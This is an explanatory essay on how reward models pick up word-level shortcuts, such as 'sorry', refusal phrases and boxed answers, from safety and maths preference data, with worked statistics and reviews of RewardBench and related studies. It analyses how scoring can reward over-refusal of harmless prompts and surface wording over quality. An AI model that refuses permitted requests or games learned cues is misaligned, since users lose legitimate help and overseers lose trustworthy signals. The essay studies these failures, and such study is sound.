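# Word-level shortcuts in safety and maths preference data, and how reward models learn them

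## Preference pairs, reward models and surface cues

A reward model gives a language model's response a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several outputs. They train the reward model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The score should reflect what made the chosen response better, such as being safe or getting the sum right. In some datasets, though, the wording alone is enough to predict the label, and a reward model can learn to score responses by their wording instead.

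In an invented safety pair, the prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car without the neighbour noticing. The chosen response is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The rejected one begins "First, find a thin strip of metal." In an invented maths pair, the prompt asks for 15% of 80. The chosen response is "We have $0.15 \cdot 80 = \boxed{12}$." The rejected one is "Let's convert the percentage first! That gives us 14. Answer: 14." A reader who had seen a few dozen similar pairs could label both correctly without seeing the prompts or thinking about car theft or percentages, by picking the response with "sorry" in the first pair and the response with the box in the second.

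### Where the pairs come from

The standard way to collect preference pairs is to ask people to compare responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the labels are noisy and depend partly on who gave them.

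Other pairs are made by combining texts of known quality, and two test sets for reward models rely heavily on this method. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which has nearly 3,000 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response, and a reward model gets it right if it scores the chosen response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) followed with 1,865 harder prompts in six domains. Most of these have one chosen response and three rejected ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

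The better and worse answers in a preference pair often come from different sources. In RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues paired reference maths solutions with wrong answers from a fine-tuned GPT-4. For some of the safety pairs, they used refusals from GPT-3.5 and harmful answers from an "uncensored" model. Text from two sources rarely has the same style, and every consistent difference in style then correlates with the label, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

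### How a reward model learns from a pair

Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another:

$$P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\text{chosen}}$ and $y_{\text{rejected}}$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". A reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives these responses the scores $r_{\text{chosen}} = r_\theta(x, y_{\text{chosen}})$ and $r_{\text{rejected}} = r_\theta(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$ is the reward margin.

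The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the $N$ pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}^{(i)} - r_{\text{rejected}}^{(i)}\big)$$

The index $i$ runs over the pairs. If the margin on a pair is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. A margin of −2, which means the pair is in the wrong order, gives a loss of 2.13. Pairs in the wrong order therefore influence training the most, while pairs with a wide positive margin have little effect.

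The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores, not on which features of the text produced it. Suppose a crude reward model checks only whether a response contains "sorry" and adds $w$ points if it does. It is trained on 100 pairs in which exactly one response contains the word, and that response is the chosen one in 90 of them. The total loss is $90\ln(1+e^{-w}) + 10\ln(1+e^{w})$, which is smallest at $w = \ln(90/10) \approx 2.2$. With that bonus, the average loss is about 0.33, down from 0.69 with no bonus, and the model gets 90% of the pairs right. A real reward model processes the whole text and can do far better. Whether it still learns something like this bonus is an empirical question, since the loss function gives no reason to rule it out.

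Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both responses' scores changes nothing, because it cancels in the margin. So a reward model can't reduce its loss just by detecting that a request is dangerous. It has to combine that information with how the response handles the request. A flat bonus for "sorry" doesn't depend on the prompt, which is one reason to expect it to be easy to learn.

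### Scalar reward models, LLM judges and implicit rewards

The model described so far is a scalar reward model. Developers build it by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that outputs a single number. The model scores each response separately.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to choose the better response or rate one on a scale. It need not have been trained on preference pairs. If a scalar model learned a shortcut from a particular dataset, a judge that never trained on that dataset has no obvious way to learn the same one, though it may have others. Malik and colleagues scored both kinds of evaluator on RewardBench 2. The scalar model with the highest overall score, one of the Skywork series, got 96.7% on safety and 77.6% on maths. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, got 88.1% on safety and 89.8%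 on maths. The differences between these 2025 models have many possible causes besides wording, but evidence about one kind of evaluator shouldn't be treated as evidence about the other.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model, or policy, on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy $\pi$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy before this training. The best policy for a given reward $r$ is

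$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the margin, and what remains is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the response has become since the reference model. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss.

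A language model's probability for a response is a product over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, including one for a word like "sorry". Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether this matters by training scalar ("explicit") and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs, with the same loss. In one experiment, the chosen responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses with 100% accuracy. On paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the words, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones dropped to about 2%, far below chance, because training had shifted them towards preferring the paraphrased disagreement.

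In a maths experiment closer to ordinary use, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on RewardMATH, a set of maths pairs. Both kinds reached about 97% on held-out pairs from it. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit models got 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, which is close to chance. The explicit models may not be checking the mathematics, since reference solutions and machine-written errors differ in more than correctness. After training on general chat data, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on maths and code, by 72.0% to 62.1%. All the models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments show that models trained on the same pairs can rely on wording to very different degrees, depending on how the reward is computed.

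### Apology, refusal and hedge

"I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains an apology and a refusal, and people often include a third element. Much of the literature on safety pairs treats the combination as a single unit.

An apology expresses regret, as in "I'm sorry about the confusion in my last message." A refusal declines the request, as in "I won't give instructions for that." A hedge expresses uncertainty, as in "This may be the right dose, though I'm not certain." A response can contain any one of these without the others.

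Models often refuse without apologising. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models phrase refusals, found that 90% of refusals were explicit, yet roughly half of the models apologised little or not at all, and none of them hedged. A search for "sorry" would miss many of those refusals. Softer refusals are even harder to catch. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, counts partial compliance as a form of refusal. In partial compliance, the response offers general information that nobody could act on, without the phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot".

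Benchmarks can also make apologies and refusals appear together. Lambert and colleagues inserted the stock sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" when a RewardBench prompt needed a refusal as one of its two responses and none of their models had produced one. Counting words can't separate the effect of the apology from the effect of the refusal in those pairs.

### When a word is a problem

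Some words should affect a reward model's score. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing a feature from an example that has both the feature and the label would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label.

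When "I can't help with that" is the reply to the car prompt, the refusal is necessary, or close to it, because a reply that gave instructions instead would no longer be the better response. But the refusal isn't sufficient, because the same sentence is a bad answer to "How do I kill a Python process?" RewardBench has 250 pairs of this type, in which the prompt is harmless but contains alarming words and the refusal is the rejected response. The final number plays the same role in the maths pair. Changing 12 to 14 makes the response wrong, but a bare "12" is right only for some questions. Words like these are part of what the label means, so a reward model that ignored them could not judge the responses correctly.

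"Sorry" is different. Delete it and "I can't help with that" declines just as firmly. Delete the box around the 12 and the arithmetic is unaffected. If such a feature still predicts the label, because of how someone put the data together, it is an artefact. (One could object that people like politeness, and an apology really does make a refusal a little better. Perhaps so, in which case part of the correlation is legitimate, but not the part that comes from pairing a polite source with a rude one.)

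The term "spurious correlation" blurs this distinction. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two meanings of the term, which can refer to a feature that predicts the label by itself or to one with no causal link to the label. In pairs where refusing is right, "sorry" is spurious in both senses, but "can't" only in the first.

An artefact becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it in place of the quality it should judge. Different evidence is therefore needed to show that a word is part of the label's meaning, that it is an artefact, or that a model uses it as a shortcut. To show that a word is part of the label's meaning, you have to decide what the correct label would be after an edit. Joshi and colleagues think knowledge of the subject often settles this, and where it doesn't, people can relabel edited examples. To show that a word is an artefact, you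 make the same judgement about edits and count the word on both sides of the pairs. The count doesn't involve a reward model, so it can't show what any reward model does.

Showing that a reward model has learned a shortcut requires testing the model, most directly by changing a response's wording, keeping its meaning, and checking whether the reward margin moves. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this during training, recording both how far the margin shifts and whether the preference flips. A flip is more serious, because a model that adds a tenth of a point for "sorry" is sensitive to the word but may still rank every pair correctly. Much stronger evidence comes from pairs in which the cue and the quality disagree, such as a curt refusal against a harmful answer that begins "Sorry for the wait! First, find a thin strip of metal." If the harmful answer wins because of the apology,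 the model is relying on the word instead of the response's quality.

The other common test is to look for a fall in accuracy on data where the correlation no longer holds. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines the failure this way. This test is weaker because new data differ from old data in many ways at once. Joshi and colleagues give an example from a task where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. Models tend to answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on one set of high-overlap sentences where the answer was "no", and 93.6% on another high-overlap set. The first set contained grammatical constructions that were rare in the training data, so some of the apparent reliance on overlap may have been unfamiliarity with the grammar.

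A search that finds no cues is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding surface cues automatically, includes a run on RewardBench 2 with no reward model to check the cues against. Among the pairs that test whether a response stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned features such as length and formatting, which counts of individual words would miss. Among the pairs that test precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues was significant. Those pairs may have no surface cues, or they may contain one that the method could not express.

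## How links between words and labels are measured

There is more than one way to turn a count of a word on each side of the pairs into a single figure, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose an invented dataset has 1,000 safety pairs, which divide as follows according to where "sorry" appears:

| | Rejected response has "sorry" | Rejected response lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen response has "sorry"** | 50 | 250 |
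| **Chosen response lacks it** | 50 | 650 |

### Paired and unpaired counts

One option is to ignore the pairing and pool all 2,000 responses. "Sorry" is in 300 of the 1,000 chosen responses (50 + 250) and in 100 of the 1,000 rejected ones (50 + 50). The odds of finding it are 300 to 700 among the chosen responses and 100 to 900 among the rejected ones, which gives an odds ratio of

$$\frac{300/700}{100/900} \approx 3.86$$

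Of the 400 responses that contain the word, 300 are chosen, so its precision as a cue is 75%.

The other option is to keep the pairs together and look only at the 300 discordant ones, where exactly one response has the word. The word is on the chosen side in 250 of them and on the rejected side in 50. The ratio of these counts, 5, is the standard estimate of the odds ratio for matched pairs. Precision on the discordant pairs is 250/300, or 83%.

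McNemar's test checks whether a split like this could be luck. If "sorry" had no connection with the label, each discordant pair would be a coin toss, and the word would land on the chosen side about 150 times out of 300, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The actual count is 100 higher than that. In general, with $b$ discordant pairs in one direction and $c$ in the other,

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{250-50}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 11.5$$

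and anything above about 2 would be unusual for a coin. The $z$ value measures how sure we can be that a link exists, which is different from how strong the link is. A word that splits 10 to 2 also has a ratio of 5, but its $z$ is only 2.3.

The paired figures suit preference data because reward models learn only from the margin between the two responses' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes their training as logistic regression on this margin. A bonus for "sorry" doesn't change the margin if both responses contain the word or neither does. So if we train the crude model from the previous section, which scores only "sorry", on this dataset, the 700 such pairs don't affect the bonus it learns. The best bonus is $\ln(250/50) \approx 1.6$ points, the logarithm of the discordant ratio.

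The unpaired odds ratio, by contrast, changes with pairs that are irrelevant to that bonus. If the 300 discordant pairs stay as they are, but 350 of the remaining 700 have "sorry" in both responses and 350 have it in neither, the unpaired odds ratio drops to 2.25. If the 700 pairs are removed, it rises to 25, while the discordant ratio is 5 in all cases.

The figures for discordant pairs don't measure how often the cue is available. "Sorry" has a precision of 83%, but it covers only 30% of the pairs. Someone who always picked the response with "sorry", and tossed a coin when the word couldn't decide, would get 250 of the discordant pairs right and about 350 of the others, or 60% overall.

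### Should any single word predict the label?

McNemar's $z$ is a special case of a test that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed for labelled text in general. For each word, they take the $n$ examples that contain it, find the share $\hat{p}$ that have a given label, and compare that with the share $p_0$ they would expect if the word carried no information:

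$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.833$, $p_0 = 0.5$ and $n = 300$, this gives 11.5 again.

The test is based on a simple model of how artefacts get into data. A person draws an example from an unbiased source. If the example has the word together with the "wrong" label, the person discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. The share of kept examples with the word that have the "right" label is then $1/(2-r)$, which is 0.5 when $r = 0$ and rises to 1 as $r$ does. The 83% in the invented dataset corresponds to $r = 0.8$, as if someone had discarded four out of five pairs in which the apology was on the rejected side. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people work like this, only that the outcome looks similar. Under this model, collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged, and the larger $n$ makes it easier to detect.

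They ran the test on SNLI, a language-inference dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Because they were testing 28,000 words, they divided the 1% significance level by 28,000, which puts the cut-off at a $z$ of about 5. With two equally likely labels, a word that occurs in 100 examples would have to appear with one label in 75% of them to reach that cut-off, while a word in 10,000 examples would need only 52.5%. Very common words can therefore reach the cut-off even if they only slightly favour one label. The two words with the highest $z$ for "neutral" were "for" and "to".

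Gardner and colleagues treat every word above the cut-off as an artefact. This depends on their strong claim that all complex language-understanding tasks are competency problems, meaning that no single feature alone gives any information about the label. In their example, the word "amazing" usually goes with praise in film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it could be sarcastic or negated.

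Refusals show a problem with the premise. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and that 900 of the prompts are harmful and 100 harmless. The refusal is the chosen response in 90% of pairs, which gives a precision of 90% and a $z$ of about 25. The $z$ is high because the dataset has more harmful prompts than harmless ones, not because of labelling mistakes or careless writing. If the dataset had 500 of each, precision would fall to 50% and $z$ to 0, but the refusal would matter just as much, since replacing it with compliance would change the correct label in every pair.

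*Informativeness and Invariance* makes the same argument with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. A review is positive if it has a positive adjective without negation or a negative adjective with negation. The negation and the adjective are both uninformative about the label only if negated and plain phrases are equally common within each class of review. Any other mix makes at least one of them predict the label, even without annotator bias. A more realistic grammar would need many such coincidences at once.

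Gardner and colleagues could reasonably reply that they accept the link between "amazing" and praise is useful for sorting reviews, but want to test whether a machine understands the reviews. A balanced set of refusals is very good for that kind of test, since a reward model that always prefers refusals scores 50% on it. So the premise works well as a rule for building test sets, but it is too broad as a definition of an artefact, and someone still has to go through the flagged words and separate "sorry" from "can't".

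### From a correlation to a model that uses it

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models had learned the links between words and labels that their test flagged. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word on its own to a trained model. On SNLI, the average predicted probability of the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was about 2 points. They note that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

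Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* replaces the single words with edits to whole examples and automates the search for cues. Their main trial used MNLI, a language-inference dataset with the same three labels as SNLI. GPT-4o reads batches of examples with the labels hidden and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. For instance, the code for "negation words in the second sentence" looks for "never", "not", "can't" and 18 similar words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if the two don't match. On MNLI, this process and merging duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 172.

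The next stage runs the code on 5,000 labelled examples, with 30% of them held back. For every combination of pattern and label, it builds a two-by-two table and applies Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability of a table at least as uneven if pattern and label were unrelated and the row and column totals stayed the same. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 tests, so about 26 would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if no pattern were related to any label. To limit these false positives, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/m$, and keeps the first $k$ results. This is meant to keep the share of false findings to at most 5% on average.

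Survivors also need an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and both results have to hold up on the examples held back. A few more filters remove patterns that are nearly universal within a label or predict it poorly, and the ten best-ranked patterns go forward. (Fisher's test uses an unpaired table, which is right for language inference, where each example stands alone. The odds ratios that Ravuru and Srivastava give for apologies and maths phrases in RewardBench 2 appear to be unpaired too, so they are comparable to the 3.86 above and not to the 5.)

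The steps so far don't use the model under test. The first check of the model uses examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. If the model relies on the pattern, it should give that label too often. Patterns that pass this check move to a second test, which edits the examples. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, the Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being told the correct label. Keeping the label fixed matters because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a model should change its prediction when an edit changes a feature the label depends on. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

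BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018–19, were trained as classifiers. Of the ten MNLI patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six, and the results were the same for all three random seeds. The largest effect came from a pattern with a modest odds ratio of 3.5, in which the two sentences share more than two words. When they no longer did, the probability of "entailment" fell by 15 points.

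The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, paired "always" or a similar word in the first sentence with "never" or a similar word in the second. It failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models may not use a strong correlation in a dataset, but the evidence is weak. The average drop was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for ordinary negation, which passed. With only 27 edited examples, a real effect of that size could easily have missed the threshold.

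One pattern combined a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second, and had an odds ratio of 5.4. On the same 78 edited examples, removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 7 points and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged ($p = 0.91$). Both models were trained on the same data, with the same correlation, but only BERT relied on the pattern.

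The results were more clearly null on two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The search again found ten patterns in each, with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and the tests found no sign that BERT relied on any of them. The average shifts were 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. However, these patterns were words like "superb" and "terrible", and each edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so other words still conveyed the praise or complaint. The result shows that BERT didn't need those particular words, but it may still have used them. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran this trial with only one seed and one model.

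On CivilComments, a dataset of comments labelled for toxicity, both models used all ten patterns, six of which included words for religious, racial or sexual identity. Retraining BERT's final layer on data balanced for the patterns raised accuracy on its worst-performing group from 59% to 72%. Balancing for the ten words most strongly tied to the label instead raised it to 65%. Those ten words were all insults, so a search limited to single words missed the identity terms. On IMDB, where the models did not use the patterns, retraining on pattern-balanced data left accuracy unchanged at 92%.

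A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. When an example contained several patterns, the edit usually removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one of them contributed.

### Classifiers that see only part of the text

Testing patterns one at a time misses cues that are weak individually but add up. Researchers can instead train a classifier on pairs with some information removed and measure how often it picks the chosen response in pairs it hasn't seen. If it does better than chance, a reward model could do the same without the missing information.

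A response-only classifier uses the response without the prompt. If it scores well, the labels can largely be predicted without judging whether a response suits the request. This may not be a flaw in the data, because some errors are visible without the prompt. For example, "0.15 × 80 = 14" is wrong whatever the prompt was. A style-only classifier uses only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "but", so a high score is much harder to explain by quality. A low score is less conclusive, because a different classifier or more features might have done better.

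*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports a related experiment with truncated responses. Reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response's tokens did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on the full text, and those trained on 25% or 33% did only slightly worse. This held for three training datasets. The result fits the idea that reward models rely heavily on opening words such as "I'm sorry". But the experiment can't show whether the models learn from wording or from quality, because a refusal is usually recognisable from its first sentence and a good answer may be good from the start.

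Formatting, rather than wording, sometimes reveals which response was chosen. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) audits the public code for LoRe, a method for modelling differences between people's preferences. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the format alone identified the chosen response in every pair. A response-only classifier would have exposed this bug. After a correction, which also discarded conversation turns with no valid rejected response, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to 59%, the same as the reward model LoRe was meant to improve on.

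*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of style-only classifiers on preference pairs. It tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants, using 2,830 pairs on the arts, lifestyle and society. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, working from a list of points the user cared about for the chosen response and from instructions to avoid those points for the rejected one. Using one model for both removes the most obvious source of artefacts. Human raters gave the rejected responses about 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, against 4.8 to 4.9 for the chosen ones. The rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so the pairs differ somewhat in general quality too.

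Ma and colleagues trained two logistic-regression classifiers on 80% of the users and tested them on the other 20%. The first used only the relative frequencies of 150 function words. The second used five numbers: the response's length in tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density.

| Accuracy (chance is 50%) | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
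| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style measures | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Every figure is well above chance, and slightly above the 60% that "sorry" alone would achieve in the invented dataset. The figures are also close to what reward models score when they don't see the user's history. Ma and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that style can't reliably separate the responses and describe the benchmark as free of stylistic shortcuts. On the arts pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, used as a judge, got 65.5%, half a point more than the function-word classifier. The classifiers had the advantage of training on pairs from the same benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.1 judges by function words, but it does show that a score in the mid-60s on these pairs is possible without reading for content.

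Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models depend on wording by having another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrase every response, then scoring the new pairs with six scalar reward models. The last column below shows each model's average over the three subjects in the benchmark's main results.

| Reward model | Original | Paraphrased | Change (points) | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
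| Skywork-V2 1B | 67.2% | 66.5% | −0.7 | 66.9% |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 65.8% | 63.7% | −2.1 | 66.8% |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 62.0% | 62.8% | +0.8 | 68.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% | −1.2 | 54.4% |
| InternLM2 7B | 68.0% | 67.1% | −0.9 | 70.9% |
| InternLM2 20B | 59.7% | 60.0% | +0.3 | 65.9% |

Paraphrasing changes accuracy by at most about 2 points, which suggests that these models' accuracy doesn't depend on exact phrasing. But for four of the six models, the "original" baseline accuracy differs from the main results by 3 to 6.5 points, although both columns should describe the same responses. Those gaps are larger than any effect of the paraphrasing. Accuracy can also stay stable when preferences flip in both directions and the flips cancel out.

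The paraphrases may not have removed the stylistic differences. As evidence that they did, Ma and colleagues report that the word overlap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 0.40 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary. That shows the wording changed, but it also means the two responses became less alike. If the chosen responses were longer or had more punctuation before paraphrasing, they may still differ in those ways. Running the two style classifiers again on the paraphrased pairs would have shown whether the differences remained.

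## Apologies and refusals in safety pairs

The word "sorry" is more common in the chosen responses of RewardBench's safety pairs than in the rejected ones. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) report a difference of nearly 23% in the appendix to *Foundational Autoraters*. They used the benchmark to test FLAMe, a family of LLM judges they had trained on more than five million human judgements.

Vu and colleagues report the finding in one short paragraph, with no table of counts or significance test, and they treat "I'm sorry" as a hedge rather than an apology. They tested their judges for several other biases, including sensitivity to length and to the order of the responses, but didn't check whether any model relied on "sorry", so their figure is evidence only about the pairs. They conclude only that developers shouldn't use RewardBench as their sole test.

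It is also unclear whether "23% more" means a relative increase or an increase of 23 percentage points. If 30% of the rejected responses contained "sorry", the share of chosen responses containing it would be 36.9% under the first reading and 53% under the second. The unpaired odds ratios would be 1.4 and 2.6 respectively.

### RewardBench's safety subsets

Lambert and colleagues assembled the 740 safety pairs from five subsets. The refusal is the chosen response in four of them and the rejected response in the fifth, where the prompts are harmless but contain alarming words.

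| Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Pairs that "always prefer the refusal" gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | 100 |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal | 100 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal | 154 |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Refusal | 136 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Helpful answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **740** | | **490 (66.2%)** |

A reward model that always preferred the refusal would score 66.2%. Lambert and colleagues give every prompt equal weight. If they had averaged the five subset scores instead, the same model would have scored 80%.

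The 250 harmless prompts ensure that nobody can reach a high score by preferring refusals alone. Even if a model gets all 490 of the other pairs right, an overall accuracy of $A$ requires it to get at least this share of the harmless prompts right:

$$\frac{740A - 490}{250}$$

ArmoRM, the top reward model on Lambert and colleagues' first leaderboard, scored 92.2% on safety, so it must have preferred the helpful answer on at least 77% of the harmless prompts. Two other models in their top 20, StarChat2 and Matter, scored 65.8% and 66.3%, about the same as the rule. They may not always have preferred refusals, though, because a model that got every harmless prompt right and half of the others would score 67%.

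The overall score still favours models that lean towards refusing. Refusals are right almost twice as often as they are wrong in this set, so if close calls are equally common in both groups, a small bonus for refusals fixes about two errors for each one it causes. Equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would remove this advantage. Separate scores for the two groups would expose it, since a model that leans towards refusing would do well on the harmful prompts and badly on the harmless ones.

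The harmless prompts do much less to guard against a preference for apologies. Nearly all the pairs compare a refusal with an answer that complies, so they don't show whether a reward model would prefer an apologetic refusal to a blunt one, or whether a harmful answer would score higher if it opened with "sorry". A model could add a large bonus for every apology and still get nearly all 740 pairs right, as long as it recognised dangerous requests well enough to outweigh that bonus on harmless ones.

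Length is a weaker cue in safety pairs than in the rest of the benchmark. Vu and colleagues found that the longer response was chosen in 41.9% of safety pairs, the closest to 50% of the five categories they measured. Always picking the shorter response would therefore be right about 58% of the time. If every refusal were shorter than the answer it was paired with, the longer response would be chosen in 33.8% of pairs, so some refusals must be longer than the answers paired with them.

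We can use the subset sizes to compare the two readings of the 23%. Suppose that only refusals contain "sorry". There are 490 refusals among the chosen responses and 250 among the rejected ones, so if the same share of refusals apologise on both sides, "sorry" is 96% more common in the chosen responses, whatever that share is. For the relative increase to be only 23%, refusals of harmless prompts would have to apologise about 1.6 times as often as refusals of harmful ones. This is possible, because models are least likely to refuse harmless prompts, so Lambert and colleagues would have needed their stock "Sorry" refusal most often there. If the 23% is instead a gap in percentage points, it would be consistent with 71% of the refusals on each side apologising.

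On the relative reading, a refusal with "sorry" is more likely to be the wrong response than a refusal without it. On the other reading, the apology may add no information once we know the response is a refusal.

On either reading, "sorry" is a poor guide to RewardBench's safety labels as a whole. Always picking the response with "sorry", and guessing at random when both or neither contain it, would give an accuracy of 50% plus half the gap between the shares of chosen and rejected responses that contain the word. That is 61.5% if the gap is 23 percentage points. On the relative reading it is at most 54%, again assuming that only refusals contain the word. Always preferring the refusal does better, at 66.2%.

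### The safety pairs in RewardBench 2

The link between apologies and labels is much stronger in RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues built the safety domain differently. They adapted 450 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should and shouldn't comply, used GPT-4o with written rubrics to judge which responses complied, and checked every example by hand. Each prompt has one response that doesn't comply and three that do.

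If the correct response in RewardBench 2's safety domain is always the one that doesn't comply, the domain doesn't penalise over-refusal, and a model that always preferred the refusal would score 100%. The best reward models in Malik and colleagues' main results scored lower, between 88.1% and 96.9%. High scores here are therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than high scores on the older benchmark's safety pairs, although the rest of RewardBench 2 is harder.

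Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's automated search for surface patterns on these responses and found 61 patterns with a significant link to the label. These are seven of the ten they list:

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about personal information, response with a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 1.00 |
| Apologetic language, such as "sorry" or "apologies" | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
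| Response opens with an apology or refusal | Chosen | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| Prompt about personal information, response with an apologetic word | Chosen | 15.6 | 0.83 |
| "Cannot", "can't" or "unable" | Chosen | 10.2 | 0.67 |
| Numbers in the response | Rejected | 2.38 | 0.82 |
| Eight or more line breaks | Rejected | 2.01 | 0.82 |

Only a quarter of the responses are chosen, so "can't" predicts a chosen response with a precision of 0.67, well over twice what random guessing would achieve. Numbers predict a rejected response with a higher precision, 0.82, but this is only slightly above the 75% of responses that are rejected overall.

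The odds ratios don't show how many responses contain each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava give no counts, but the odds ratio and the precision together nearly determine them. The 450 prompts have 1,800 responses, and the published figures come from the 30% held back for checking, which is about 135 chosen and 405 rejected responses. If apologetic language appears in eight of the chosen responses and one of the rejected ones, its precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and its odds ratio is

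$$\frac{8/127}{1/404} \approx 25.4$$

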